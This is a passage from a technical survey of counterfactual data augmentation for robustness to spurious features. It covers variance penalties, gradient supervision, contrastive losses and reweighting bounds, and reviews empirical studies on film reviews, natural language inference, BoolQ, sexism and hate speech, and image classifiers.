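### Grouping pictures of the same object

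In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) extend the idea from pairs to groups of any size, and from edits to ordinary photographs. They divide the features behind an image into core features and "style" features, such as image quality, brightness or posture. Their method doesn't require anyone to name the style features, only to identify some images that show the same object, for example the same person wearing glasses in several photographs.

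Images with the same label and the same object identity form a group S<sub>j</sub>. The penalty is the variance of the scores within each group, averaged over all m groups:

$$\hat{C} = \frac{V_1 + \cdots + V_m}{m}, \qquad V_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{i\in S_j}\big(s(x_i)-\bar{s}_j\big)^2,$$

where s̄<sub>j</sub> is the group's mean score and n<sub>j</sub> is the number of images in it. An image without a partner contributes zero. For a pair, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference, so this is the consistency penalty again. The training objective is the average loss on all images plus λĈ. Ordinary regularisation, which shrinks all the weights, reduces differences between people along with differences between photographs of one person. This penalty targets only the latter.

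The theory protects against a set of *style interventions*, which add a shift Δ to the style features and leave the label, the identity and the core features alone. The set of strength ξ contains the shifts with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^{\top}\,\Sigma_{y,\text{id}}^{-1}\,\Delta\big] \leq \xi,$$

where Σ<sub>y,id</sub> is the covariance of the style features among images of one object. A shift therefore counts as large if it is large compared with the usual variation between pictures of the same thing. Unlike the interventions in Lemma 1, these can also push a feature beyond any value in the training data.

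Their first theorem covers arbitrarily strong interventions, where ξ goes to infinity. It assumes that style affects the image linearly, through a matrix W, and that the classifier is a logistic regression with weights θ. A shift Δ in style then changes the score by Δ<sup>⊤</sup>W<sup>⊤</sup>θ. Unless W<sup>⊤</sup>θ is exactly zero, shifts can move the score arbitrarily far in the wrong direction, and the logistic loss grows without limit. Pooling fits a finite random sample in which style is related to the label by chance, so W<sup>⊤</sup>θ is almost surely not zero and the worst-case loss is infinite.

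With an infinitely heavy penalty, the classifier must give the same score to all images of the same object. Two such images differ only in style, so giving them equal scores rules out sensitivity to one direction of style. Once there are at least as many of these comparisons as style features, W<sup>⊤</sup>θ must be zero, so the score no longer depends on style. The penalised classifier's worst-case loss then approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows.

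This contrast is starker than users would see in practice, because under the theorem a classifier that puts a negligible weight on style has the same infinite loss as one that uses little else. A second theorem, which covers small shifts, is more useful for choosing λ. To a first approximation, the worst-case loss over interventions of strength ξ equals the ordinary loss plus √ξ times the average standard deviation of the loss within a group. A developer who expects style to shift by half its usual spread should therefore penalise that standard deviation with a weight of one half.

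Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen tested the method on 20,000 photographs of celebrities, training a small convolutional network to detect glasses. They compressed the pictures showing glasses more heavily, a change that people can barely see. The ordinary network misclassified 2% of new pictures with the same pattern, but 65% when the pictures without glasses were the more compressed ones. They then paired 5,000 of the pictures showing glasses with copies at slightly different compression levels. Adding the copies to the training data left the error at about 65%. Applying the variance penalty to the same copies lowered it to 13%.

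Pooling was unlikely to help here because all the copies showed glasses and were heavily compressed, so compression predicted glasses just as well as before. An editor following Lemma 1 would also have compressed pictures without glasses and added sharp pictures with glasses. The experiment does show that a penalty can work with edits that vary an attribute without balancing it. The same happened with 1,850 pictures of horses and elephants, including 250 grey copies of elephant pictures added by the researchers. Pooling these copies only added more grey elephants, and the network's error rose from 24% on ordinary pictures to just over half when the horses were grey and the elephants reddish. With the penalty, the error was about 30% on both sets.

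The penalty also has a drawback, since the penalised network was worse on ordinary pictures. Grouping different photographs of the same person wearing glasses, instead of edited copies, worked less well. The error was 28% under reversed compression and 13% under the original pattern, where pooling had an error of 2%. Such photographs differ in many ways at once, which makes compression harder to isolate. A few groups may be enough when the style is simple. In drawings of stick figures whose posture was correlated with their age, 50 pairs among 20,000 images cut the error under a changed pattern from 41% to 9%, though results with 20 pairs varied widely.

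### Training on the worst edit

Another option is to compute the loss on every version of an example and train on the highest:

$$\sum_i \max\Big\{\ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big),\; \ell\big(h(x'_i), y_i\big)\Big\}.$$

When examples come in pairs, training on the version with the higher loss is the same as pooling the pairs and penalising the standard deviation of the loss within each pair, with a weight of one. This is because the larger of two numbers a and b is their average plus half their difference, (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, and half their difference is their standard deviation.

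This objective is an upper bound on worst-case risk, but it can be loose. An intervention in $\mathcal{P}$ can assign caregivers according to the patient's condition, whereas the objective takes the maximum over caregivers for each patient separately. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of the notes in one caregiver's style and 10% in another's, for every condition, but never on both versions of the same patient's note. Its worst-case risk is 10%, while its average worst-edit error is 20%.

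Training on the worst edit can still lead to a better choice of feature than training on the average when the core feature is less reliable under some attribute values. In the earlier example of magazine and forum reviews, pooling favoured words of praise and blame, which are wrong 40% of the time on the forum, over closing advice, which is wrong 30% of the time in both places. If rewriting a review for the other place leaves the advice unchanged, the advice has a worst-edit error of 30% and the words have one of at least 40%, so training on the worst edit favours the advice. However, this method is more sensitive to bad edits. If one of ten copies no longer fits its label, pooling gives it a tenth of the copies' weight, but training on the worst edit may use that copy and ignore every other version of the review.

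### Using edits that flip the label

When an edit changes the label, the model should give the two versions different answers, so a consistency penalty doesn't apply. Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use the direction of the edit instead. The gradient of a score shows how strongly it responds to a small change in each input feature. Their *gradient supervision* adds a loss that is lowest when the gradient points from the original to the edit:

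$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GS}} = 1 - \frac{\nabla_x s(x_i)\cdot (x'_i - x_i)}{\lVert\nabla_x s(x_i)\rVert\;\lVert x'_i - x_i\rVert}.$$

Suppose a review has two numerical features, verdict and genre, and the edit raises only the verdict. If the score responds equally to both features, the cosine between the score's gradient and the edit is 0.71, and the loss, which is one minus the cosine, is 0.29. The loss reaches zero when the score no longer responds to genre. The inputs are numerical representations of texts or images. The extra loss requires two more backward passes per batch.

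Teney and colleagues tested this with Kaushik and colleagues' edited film reviews and a simple classifier that averages word representations. On restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, accuracy was 82.8% without the edited reviews, 87.4% with pooling and 88.8% with gradient supervision. Accuracy fell to 57.4% when they paired reviews at random, so the benefit depends on genuine pairs. Their result for questions about images is weaker evidence. Accuracy rose from 46.0% with pooling to 46.8% with gradient supervision, but the gain came from yes/no questions, and they warn that even random answers to these can score above 60%. On questions with neither yes/no nor numerical answers, accuracy fell from 46.0% to 45.9%.

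Gradient supervision also discourages the model from using anything the editor left alone, including other words that express a verdict. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, try to counter this over-reliance on edited words with a *contrastive loss*. It pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. For a text i and another text p with the same label, the loss is

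$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(i,p)/\tau}}{e^{\,\text{sim}(i,p)/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{\,\text{sim}(i,n)/\tau}},$$

averaged over all such p in the batch. The sum over n covers the texts with other labels, sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The total objective is λ times this loss plus 1 − λ times the usual classification loss.

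Each batch contains both an original text and its edit. The two differ in only a few words, so the model learns to use those words to separate them. The other texts with different labels differ from the original in many more ways, so separating them from it teaches the model to use the rest of the text too. Very large batches weakened the method, probably because the ordinary texts then far outnumbered the edits.

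Qiu and colleagues compared several methods on the same human edits. They also tested a contrastive method that replaces the edits with back-translations (paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back). The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, on data from other sources.

| Task and model | Pooled edits | Gradient supervision | PairCFR | Contrastive loss, back-translations |
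|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | 86.3 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 85.8 |
| Sentiment, RoBERTa | 87.7 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| Inference, BERT | 52.7 | 54.2 | 55.6 | 52.4 |
| Inference, RoBERTa | 63.8 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 |

PairCFR did best in every row, by between 0.6 and 1.4 points. Gradient supervision was less reliable. With a third model, T5, it reduced sentiment accuracy from 88.1% to 86.2%. All three models are small by current standards. The last column matters most when deciding whether to pay for edits. With RoBERTa, the stronger of the two models in the table, the contrastive loss without any human edits beat pooled edits on both tasks and came within a point of PairCFR. Much of PairCFR's advantage over pooling there may therefore come from the loss rather than the edits.

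### What edits add to reweighting

*Reweighting* aims at the same unconfounded distribution as Lemma 1 without any edits. It counts the rare combinations of label and attribute more heavily. Interventions on C do not change what inputs look like for a given label and attribute, so P(X | Y, C) is the same in the training data and under $P_\perp$. It cancels when we divide one distribution by the other, which gives the weight

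$$w(y,c) = \frac{P_\perp(x,y,c)}{P_{\text{train}}(x,y,c)} = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,c)}.$$

This version keeps each attribute value as common as it is in the training data. With these weights and unlimited data, the average training loss equals the average loss under $P_\perp$.

Suppose both labels and both attribute values are equally common, so P(y)P(c) is 1/4. If C agrees with the label in 90% of examples, each of the two agreeing combinations has probability 0.45, and its examples get weight 0.25/0.45, or 0.56. Each disagreeing combination has probability 0.05, and its examples get weight 5. At 99% agreement, the probabilities are 0.495 and 0.005, and the weights are 0.505 and 50. Of 1,000 examples, the ten in which C disagrees with the label then have half the total weight, and one more mistake among them raises the estimated error by five percentage points.

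Feder, Wald and colleagues use a general bound to describe this effect. For a given classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \leq \hat{R}_w(h) + \sqrt{\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[w^2]\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \frac{w_{\max}\log(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

They express E[w²] and w<sub>max</sub> as divergences that measure the dependence between Y and C. Their printed formula swaps the two distributions; the bound requires the mean squared weight. If Y and C are independent, every weight is 1. In the binary example, where C agrees with the label with probability p, the mean squared weight is 1/(4p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

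With perfect edits, the corresponding bound is

$$R_{P_\perp}(h) \leq \hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Y and C are no longer dependent because every patient now contributes one equally weighted note in each caregiver's style. Editing the 990 examples in which C agrees with the label produces 990 in which it disagrees, so the estimate no longer relies on only ten such cases. The edited notes are not independent observations, so N still counts patients, but they add the editor's knowledge of how the attribute changes a text.

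| Quantity | C agrees in 90% of cases | C agrees in 99% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weight where C agrees | 0.56 | 0.505 |
| Weight where C disagrees | 5 | 50 |
| Mean squared weight | 2.8 | 25 |
| Margin of error with reweighting (N = 1,000, δ = 5%) | 14 points | 54 points |
| Margin of error with perfect edits (same N and δ) | 5.5 points | 5.5 points |

These margins are upper limits, so the actual errors may be much smaller. When the edits are imperfect, the bound also includes the distance between the edits and the true counterfactuals, which does not shrink as N grows. Reweighting should therefore outperform imperfect edits given enough data. In a simulation by Feder, Wald and colleagues with 600 examples, reweighting did better only when the edits were badly wrong. In a second simulation, with a strong correlation and increasing sample sizes, reweighting eventually outperformed edits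 that moved the spurious features only about a fifth of the way to their new values.

Edits also did better in their tests on real text. They selected restaurant reviews so that mentioning food correlated with the overall rating. Accuracy was 64% with ordinary training, 68% with reweighting and 75% with edits written by GPT-4. The advantage was smaller for classifiers that find demographic details in clinical notes from a different source. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 66.9 with ordinary training, 70.0 with reweighting and 71.9 with edits.

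Reweighting also requires a record of the attribute for every training example, and at least some examples of every combination of attribute and label. If C agrees with the label in all 1,000 examples, reweighting cannot supply the missing combinations. An editor can still write examples of them, and a consistency penalty can work without them if the available pairs vary C.

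## Do human-edited texts improve accuracy in new domains?

The bounds for perfect edits don't account for the effort of writing each edit, which could instead go into writing additional ordinary examples. In comparisons of training sets of equal size, human edits usually raised scores on new kinds of text by about two to ten points for sentiment, sexism and hate speech, but brought no gain for natural language inference. For question answering, edits were worthwhile only if changing a question cost clearly less than writing a new one.

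### How crowdworkers edited the texts

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, admitting only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%. In all, 518 people contributed to the final data. The researchers took a standard collection of IMDb film reviews, dropped the longest fifth, and drew 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. For each review, two workers then reversed the verdict, leaving the rest of the text unchanged where they could.

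Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2% because the verdict had not changed or the text was spam. They dropped 60 reviews for which neither revision passed and kept one randomly chosen revision of each remaining review. This left 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing, each paired with its revision.

The workers reversed verdicts in many ways. Some replaced an adjective, while others wrote that a film's world was "supposed to be fantastic", put quotation marks around "realistic" to suggest sarcasm, or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers with the same review mostly changed different words. Of the words that at least one of them changed, both changed only 25.5% on average. This overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest.

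For natural language inference, the researchers drew pairs from SNLI, each made up of a scene description (the premise) and a second sentence (the hypothesis). Workers revised either the hypothesis or the premise to make each of the other two labels correct. For example, given a premise about students in a lecture hall, changing "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field" turned an entailment into a contradiction. Three other workers checked each pair's label, and the researchers settled disagreements. After discarding about 9% of the data, they had 6,664 revised training pairs, four for each of 1,666 originals.

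In pilot studies, revising a review took about five minutes and revising a sentence took about four. The researchers paid $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check, and spent $10,778 in all.

### Accuracy on revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on the originals, the revisions, or both. The table gives results for three: a support vector machine (SVM), which here assigns weights to individual words; a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that processes text in both directions and has no prior training on language; and BERT. Each cell shows percentage accuracy on original test reviews, then on revised ones.

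| Training data | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,707 revisions | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| Both (3,414 reviews) | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on revisions, and doubling the number of originals hardly helped. The SVM trained only on revisions did poorly on originals, because "horror" tended to appear in favourable reviews in its training data. BERT, which was pretrained on a large body of other text, lost only five points of accuracy when trained on originals and tested on revisions.

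The sentiment of the revisions seems easier to detect than that of the originals. An SVM trained and tested on revisions was 91.2% accurate, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on originals. "Bad", "great" and "best" were among the words that workers inserted most often. Unedited texts therefore give a better test of whether the edits help.

### Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

Kaushik and colleagues tested accuracy in new domains on Amazon reviews from six product categories, tweets, and Yelp reviews. They compared classifiers trained on a mix of 3,414 original and revised texts with classifiers trained on 3,414 originals. Training on the mix gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 pairings of five classifiers with three test sources, all except ELMo on Amazon reviews.

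These test sets had unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts, so a classifier could gain or lose accuracy merely by favouring one answer. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, repeated the comparison on balanced test sets. With four classifiers, training on the edited texts now gave higher accuracy in all 12 cases, by between 1.7 and 10.2 points.

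| Test data | SVM, originals only | SVM, half edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, half edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| Amazon, balanced | 74.5 | 79.3 | 80.0 | 83.3 |
| Twitter, balanced | 63.1 | 66.8 | 72.6 | 82.8 |
| Yelp, balanced | 81.9 | 85.6 | 84.3 | 86.6 |

The edits consistently improved accuracy in new domains, but the size of the gain varied. With balancing, BERT's gain rose from 3.6 to 10.2 points on tweets but fell from 4.1 to 2.3 on Yelp. As the theory predicts, the edits reduced accuracy in the old domain, where genre still correlates with the verdict. On original film reviews, BERT was right 88.5% of the time when trained with edits and 90.2% when trained with the same number of originals.

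### A linear model with measurement noise

The second study also offers an explanation for these gains. Suppose a hidden common cause z affects both a core feature x₁ and a spurious feature x₂, and only x₁ affects the outcome y:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = a x_1 + u_y,$$

where the u terms are independent noise. If a linear regression sees x₁ exactly, it gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight zero, although x₂ and y are correlated. The result changes if the regression sees x₁ only with a measurement error of variance σ<sub>ε</sub>². The weights then become

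$$\hat\beta_1 = \frac{aD}{D + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 V_2}, \qquad \hat\beta_2 = \frac{abc\,\sigma_z^2\,\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{D + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 V_2},$$

where V₂ = c²σ<sub>z</sub>² + σ₂² is the variance of x₂ and D = σ₁²V₂ + b²σ<sub>z</sub>²σ₂². The spurious feature now has a use: it carries information about z, and so about the part of x₁ that the measurement missed. If every coefficient and variance is 1, the weights are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.2 for x₂. As the measurement error grows, the first approaches zero and the second approaches 0.5.

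Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents a review's verdict imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement error even though the words themselves are recorded exactly. An editor who rewrites the verdict sets x₁ without regard to z. This breaks the correlation between x₂ and y, so the model gives x₂ no weight, however poorly it measures x₁.

If all parameters are 1 and the edited values of x₁ vary as much as the original ones, training on edits raises the mean squared error from 1.60 to 1.67 on data like the training data. If the link between z and x₂ then reverses (c = −1), the error of the model trained on edits stays at 1.67, while the ordinary regression's error rises to 1.92.

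When the label causes the core feature, as in the clinical notes, a regression gives weight to both features even without measurement error, unless the core feature completely determines the label. Edits remove the weight on the spurious feature in this case too. Kaushik and colleagues call the analysis speculative and don't claim that it fully explains the results, but they could check its prediction that noise in the core feature makes a model rely more on the spurious feature, and vice versa.

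### Replacing edited or unedited words with noise

To check this, they replaced some words in the 1,707 original training reviews with random ones from the vocabulary. In one version they replaced words the editors had changed, and in the other, words the editors had left alone. They did not change the test reviews. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five runs, after they had replaced all words of one kind.

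| Classifier and test data | No noise | Edited words replaced | Unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| SVM, Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 |
| SVM, Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 |
| BERT, film reviews | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| BERT, Amazon | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| BERT, Yelp | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaves as the linear model predicts. On film reviews, the two kinds of noise did similar damage. On Yelp, noise in the edited words reduced the classifier to guessing, while noise in the unedited words made it slightly better, even though the unedited words make up most of a review. (The starting figure of 87.8% is odd, because the same paper elsewhere gives 80.0% for an SVM trained on these reviews. The contrast on Amazon and Yelp doesn't depend on it.)

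BERT's results fit the prediction less well. Replacing 30% of the unedited words raised the model's accuracy to 79.2% on Amazon and 85.1% on Yelp, but replacing all of them lowered it by about 14 points on both. Random words also destroy the sentence structure that BERT uses, which may outweigh the benefit of losing spurious cues.

The researchers repeated the test with words selected automatically, using a neural network's attention weights. Replacing the selected words reduced the SVM's accuracy on Yelp to 75.9%, and replacing the others reduced it to 74.4%. The sharp contrast appeared only when people had identified the words. This supports the idea that editors change the words whose meaning carries over to new domains, but it doesn't establish that training on their edits is the best way to use that knowledge.

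For natural language inference, the researchers used sentence pairs in which people had marked at least ten words as reasons for the label. They tested BERT on MNLI, which has the same task but more varied sources. On the "matched" half of MNLI, noise in the marked words reduced BERT's accuracy from 75.6% to 53.3%, while noise in the unmarked words reduced it to 70.8%. However, many of these pairs had far more marked words than unmarked ones, so noise in the marked words also destroyed more text.

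### No gain for natural language inference

In the first study, Kaushik and colleagues tested their inference models only on SNLI pairs and revisions of them. The edits weakened a known shortcut in SNLI, where the label can often be predicted from the hypothesis alone. A Bi-LSTM that saw only the hypothesis was 60.2% accurate after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% accurate after training on 1,666 originals and their revisions. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. On revised pairs, BERT was 67.1% accurate after training on the 1,666 originals and their revisions, compared with 55.4% after training on 8,300 originals and 64.3% after training on 500,000.

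Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested the same edits in a new domain. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on three sets: the 8,300 originals and revisions, 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and the originals alone. To reduce the influence of chance, they drew the unedited set five times and trained 20 versions of the model in each round, with varying settings.

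On MNLI, the edits helped compared with the smaller set of originals alone, but not compared with the same number of unedited pairs. Results on most of the test sets for particular kinds of reasoning followed the same pattern.

Results were worse on the negation set, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing its relation to the premise. Models trained with the edits did worse here than those trained on either unedited set, including the small one. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and the label "contradiction". If editors keep using the same word to produce a label, that word becomes a better predictor of the label. Kaushik and colleagues' counts fit this explanation, since "no" is among the ten words that workers inserted most often when they rewrote a hypothesis to turn entailment into contradiction.

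The edited set was also less varied. It contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set and 21,500 in the originals alone. This may help explain why inference differs from sentiment. In the sentiment comparison, each original had one revision, so the edited training set had half as many independent reviews as the unedited one. Each inference pair had four revisions, so the edited set had only a fifth as many independent pairs. Joshi and He attribute the mixed results to the edits varying too few of the features that matter.

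### Extra examples, equal size or equal cost

Whether edits appear to help depends on what they are compared with. Comparing originals plus edits with the originals alone shows whether edits are useful to someone who already has them, but any gain could come from the larger training set. Comparing edits with an equal number of new examples shows whether an edit improves a model more than a new example does. A developer deciding which of the two to buy needs a comparison at a fixed budget.

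*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) provides evidence on all three comparisons from one task, BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions about short passages. Crowdworkers changed questions to flip the answer, adding or removing at most four words. They could see how confident a trained model was in the right answer, and the instructions encouraged them to keep trying until its confidence was low. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers removed those that were ambiguous or that the passage didn't settle. This produced a set of 17,000 questions from about 4,000 originals.

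Let a new question cost one unit and an edited one r units. If each of C original questions forms a cluster with c − 1 edits, the budget is

$$b = \big(1 + (c-1)\,r\big)\,C.$$

A budget of 1,500 units buys 1,500 unrelated questions. If an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1), the same budget buys 375 clusters of four, which is also 1,500 questions. If an edit costs a third as much, a cluster of one new question and three edits costs two units, so the budget buys 750 clusters, or 3,000 questions.

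The researchers trained RoBERTa on such sets and tested it on ordinary BoolQ questions, 339 expert-edited BoolQ questions, and 260 yes/no questions from the MultiRC dataset.

- **Extra examples.** Adding all the edited training questions to BoolQ raised accuracy from 71.1% to 76.4% on the expert edits and from 70.3% to 78.8% on MultiRC. On ordinary BoolQ questions it fell slightly, from 86.1% to 85.5%.
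- **Equal size.** With 3,700 questions in every training set, it made no difference on two of the three test sets whether the questions were unrelated or came in clusters.
- **Equal cost.** Edits helped when r was 0.6 or lower. At r = 0.33, the gain was about 10 points on the expert edits and 5 on MultiRC.

These gains are uncertain because the test has so few questions. With 260 questions and an accuracy near 75%, the standard error of each accuracy score is about 2.7 points, so a 5-point gain on MultiRC is suggestive at best.

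Khashabi and colleagues present their results as a case for edits, but Huang and colleagues cite the same results as evidence that edits bring little benefit. They disagree mostly about r. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and estimated that a new one might cost $0.60, though they didn't know what the BoolQ questions had actually cost. Huang and colleagues assume that editing an example takes about as long as writing one, which would put r close to 1 and remove the advantage of editing.

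For film reviews, the price comparison is even less favourable to revisions. Kaushik and colleagues paid two workers $0.65 each to revise every review, so one usable revision cost about $1.30, while tens of thousands of labelled reviews already existed. When they added the 1,707 revisions to 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 88.3% to 93.9% and its accuracy on originals stayed at 93.2%. However, they did not report results on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp for these larger training sets, so their out-of-domain gains are evidence of an edit's value only when originals are scarce.

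The 500,000 SNLI pairs contained the same shortcut as the 8,300, and BERT trained on them was still less accurate on revised pairs than BERT trained on the small set with edits. If no amount of ordinary data can substitute for the edits, their price isn't decisive, and a developer worried about the worst case could have reason to pay for them even though they don't improve accuracy on MNLI.

### Sexism and hate speech

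Studies of abusive posts have mostly kept the size of the training set fixed. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, replaced part of the original training data with human-edited texts and tested BERT on data from the original source and a new one. The table shows F1, averaged over the two classes and multiplied by 100.

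| Task | Old source, originals only | Old source, with edits | New source, originals only | New source, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89 | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Sexism | 84 | 81 | 56 | 66 |
| Hate speech | 98 | 93 | 63 | 66 |

As with the film reviews, the edits helped on the new source and hurt on the old one. Sen and colleagues also looked at the words that a simpler classifier weighted most heavily. When it was trained without the edits, these included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. When it was trained with them, more of the top words were emotional words, gendered words and slurs.

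A classifier may gain little from relying on gendered words to detect sexism. Sexist posts usually contain them, but so do many harmless posts, including complaints about sexism. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) therefore tested the classifiers on posts that mention gender or another identity in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. Training with edited texts raised the false alarm rate in seven of eight comparisons. On one sexism test set, BERT wrongly flagged 37% of harmless posts, up from 16% without the edited texts.

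The same classifier missed 33% of sexist posts instead of 64%, partly because it had become more likely to flag anything that mentions gender. Its average error over the two classes still fell from 40% to 35%, and the higher of its two error rates fell from 64% to 37%. The edits therefore improved its worst-group error, but it also wrongly flagged more harmless posts about gender, which left the people who write them worse off.

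The way workers made the edits helps explain this. They turned sexist posts into harmless ones but never the reverse, and 79% of their edits changed a gendered word. For example, "Females should not commentate on sport" became "AI should not commentate on sport". A training set with many such pairs has fewer gendered words among its harmless posts, so these words become stronger evidence of sexism.

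The one exception was BERT trained on hate speech. On HateCheck, a set of short test cases, its false alarms fell from 24% to 8%. Over half of the hate speech edits changed emotional words, which may have helped BERT classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. Mixing edits to identity words with other kinds of edits also reduced false alarms, without lowering F1.

In a third study, *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) used a wider range of test data, with several sources for each task. They trained RoBERTa on datasets of equal size. Training on human edits raised F1 on nearly all the new sources. Human edits gave the best average for hate speech, while a mix of human and machine-written edits did best for sexism.

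### Evidence from newer models

Nearly all the classifiers in these studies date from 2018 to 2021 or use older designs, so the results may not carry over to current models. Pretraining on large amounts of text already seems to provide part of the benefit of edits. After training on 1,707 original reviews, the SVM lost 29 points of accuracy on revised reviews, the Bi-LSTM lost 24 and BERT lost only 5. But the edits helped BERT more than the SVM in a new domain, adding 5.1 points on Amazon reviews compared with 2.4.

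A developer may also no longer need to train a separate classifier. In their 2023 study, Sen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a few labelled examples in its prompt, and it often did better than RoBERTa trained with edited texts. ChatGPT did poorly on a sexism data set published after its launch, which suggests that its training data may have included some of the older test sets.

Nobody appears to have repeated the equal-size or equal-cost comparison with human edits on a model from 2025 or 2026. *COFFEQA* (2026) states that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention". *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses Kaushik and colleagues' revised sentence pairs only to test classifiers trained on edits generated by language models.

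## What happens when the edits miss something?

The guarantees so far depend on edits that vary everything they need to. Real edits have limited *coverage*, the share of spurious attributes, core features and contexts that they vary. An editor may overlook a spurious attribute, rewrite only some of the words that determine the label, or misjudge the context in which a text was written. These gaps affect worst-case risk in different ways.

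### Spurious attributes that the editor overlooks

Suppose we add a second spurious attribute to the earlier example with two cues. C₁ now agrees with the label in 90% of the training data, C₂ in 85% and the core feature in 80%. Both labels are equally common, and the cues are independent given the label. An editor adds a copy of every example with C₁ flipped but doesn't notice C₂.

In the combined data, C₁ agrees with the label half the time and carries no information about it. Of the other two cues, C₂ alone is right in 17% of all examples and the core feature alone in 12%, so the most accurate rule follows C₂. An intervention can make C₂ disagree with the label in every example, which reduces the rule's accuracy to 0%.

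Without any edits, the most accurate rule is a majority vote of the three cues. When C₁ disagrees with the other two, the odds are 68 to 27 that the other two are right. The table gives the accuracy of the best rule for each training set.

| Test data | No edits | C₁ edited | C₁ and C₂ edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the original training data | 94% | 85% | 80% |
| C₁ always disagrees with the label | 68% | 85% | 80% |
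| C₂ always disagrees with the label | 72% | 0% | 80% |
| Both always disagree | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Worst-case accuracy stays at 0% until the edits cover both attributes. Editing C₁ alone protects the model against changes in C₁ but makes it much more vulnerable to changes in C₂, because C₁ no longer outweighs C₂ when C₂ predicts the wrong label.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues found the same effect in trained image classifiers (*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, 2022). They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a second object each match the type of car in 95% of training pictures. An ordinary network was 97.8% accurate on data with the same pattern. Its accuracy fell by 14.6 points when only the background didn't match the car, by 11.3 points when only the object didn't, and by 68.5 points when neither did. They then used a training method that focuses on whichever group has the highest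 loss, and gave it labels for the background only. The drop for mismatched backgrounds shrank to 4.2 points, but the drop for mismatched objects grew to 26.9.

That method reweights examples rather than editing them. A method that edited the pictures had a much weaker side effect. It eliminated the drop for unusual objects, while the drop for unusual backgrounds grew only from 15.3 to 16.0 points. When both were unusual, the drop fell from 69.2 to 19.4 points.

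Li and colleagues also found a spurious attribute in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had used for more than a decade. Many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fell from 76% to 49%. Nobody had written edits for the watermark because nobody knew about it. Edits that changed the texture of training pictures slightly increased its effect. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points with those edits and by 30 without them, though ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference amounts to three pictures.

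"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" proposes a remedy that trains a separate final layer for each type of edit and combines the layers' answers. On UrbanCars, it reduced the accuracy drop to 5.9 points when both the background and the nearby object were unusual for the type of car. The method still requires a list of the attributes to edit.

### Core features that the editor leaves alone

Label-flipping edits don't require a list of spurious attributes, because they balance every attribute the editor leaves unchanged. The drawback is that these attributes can include core features.

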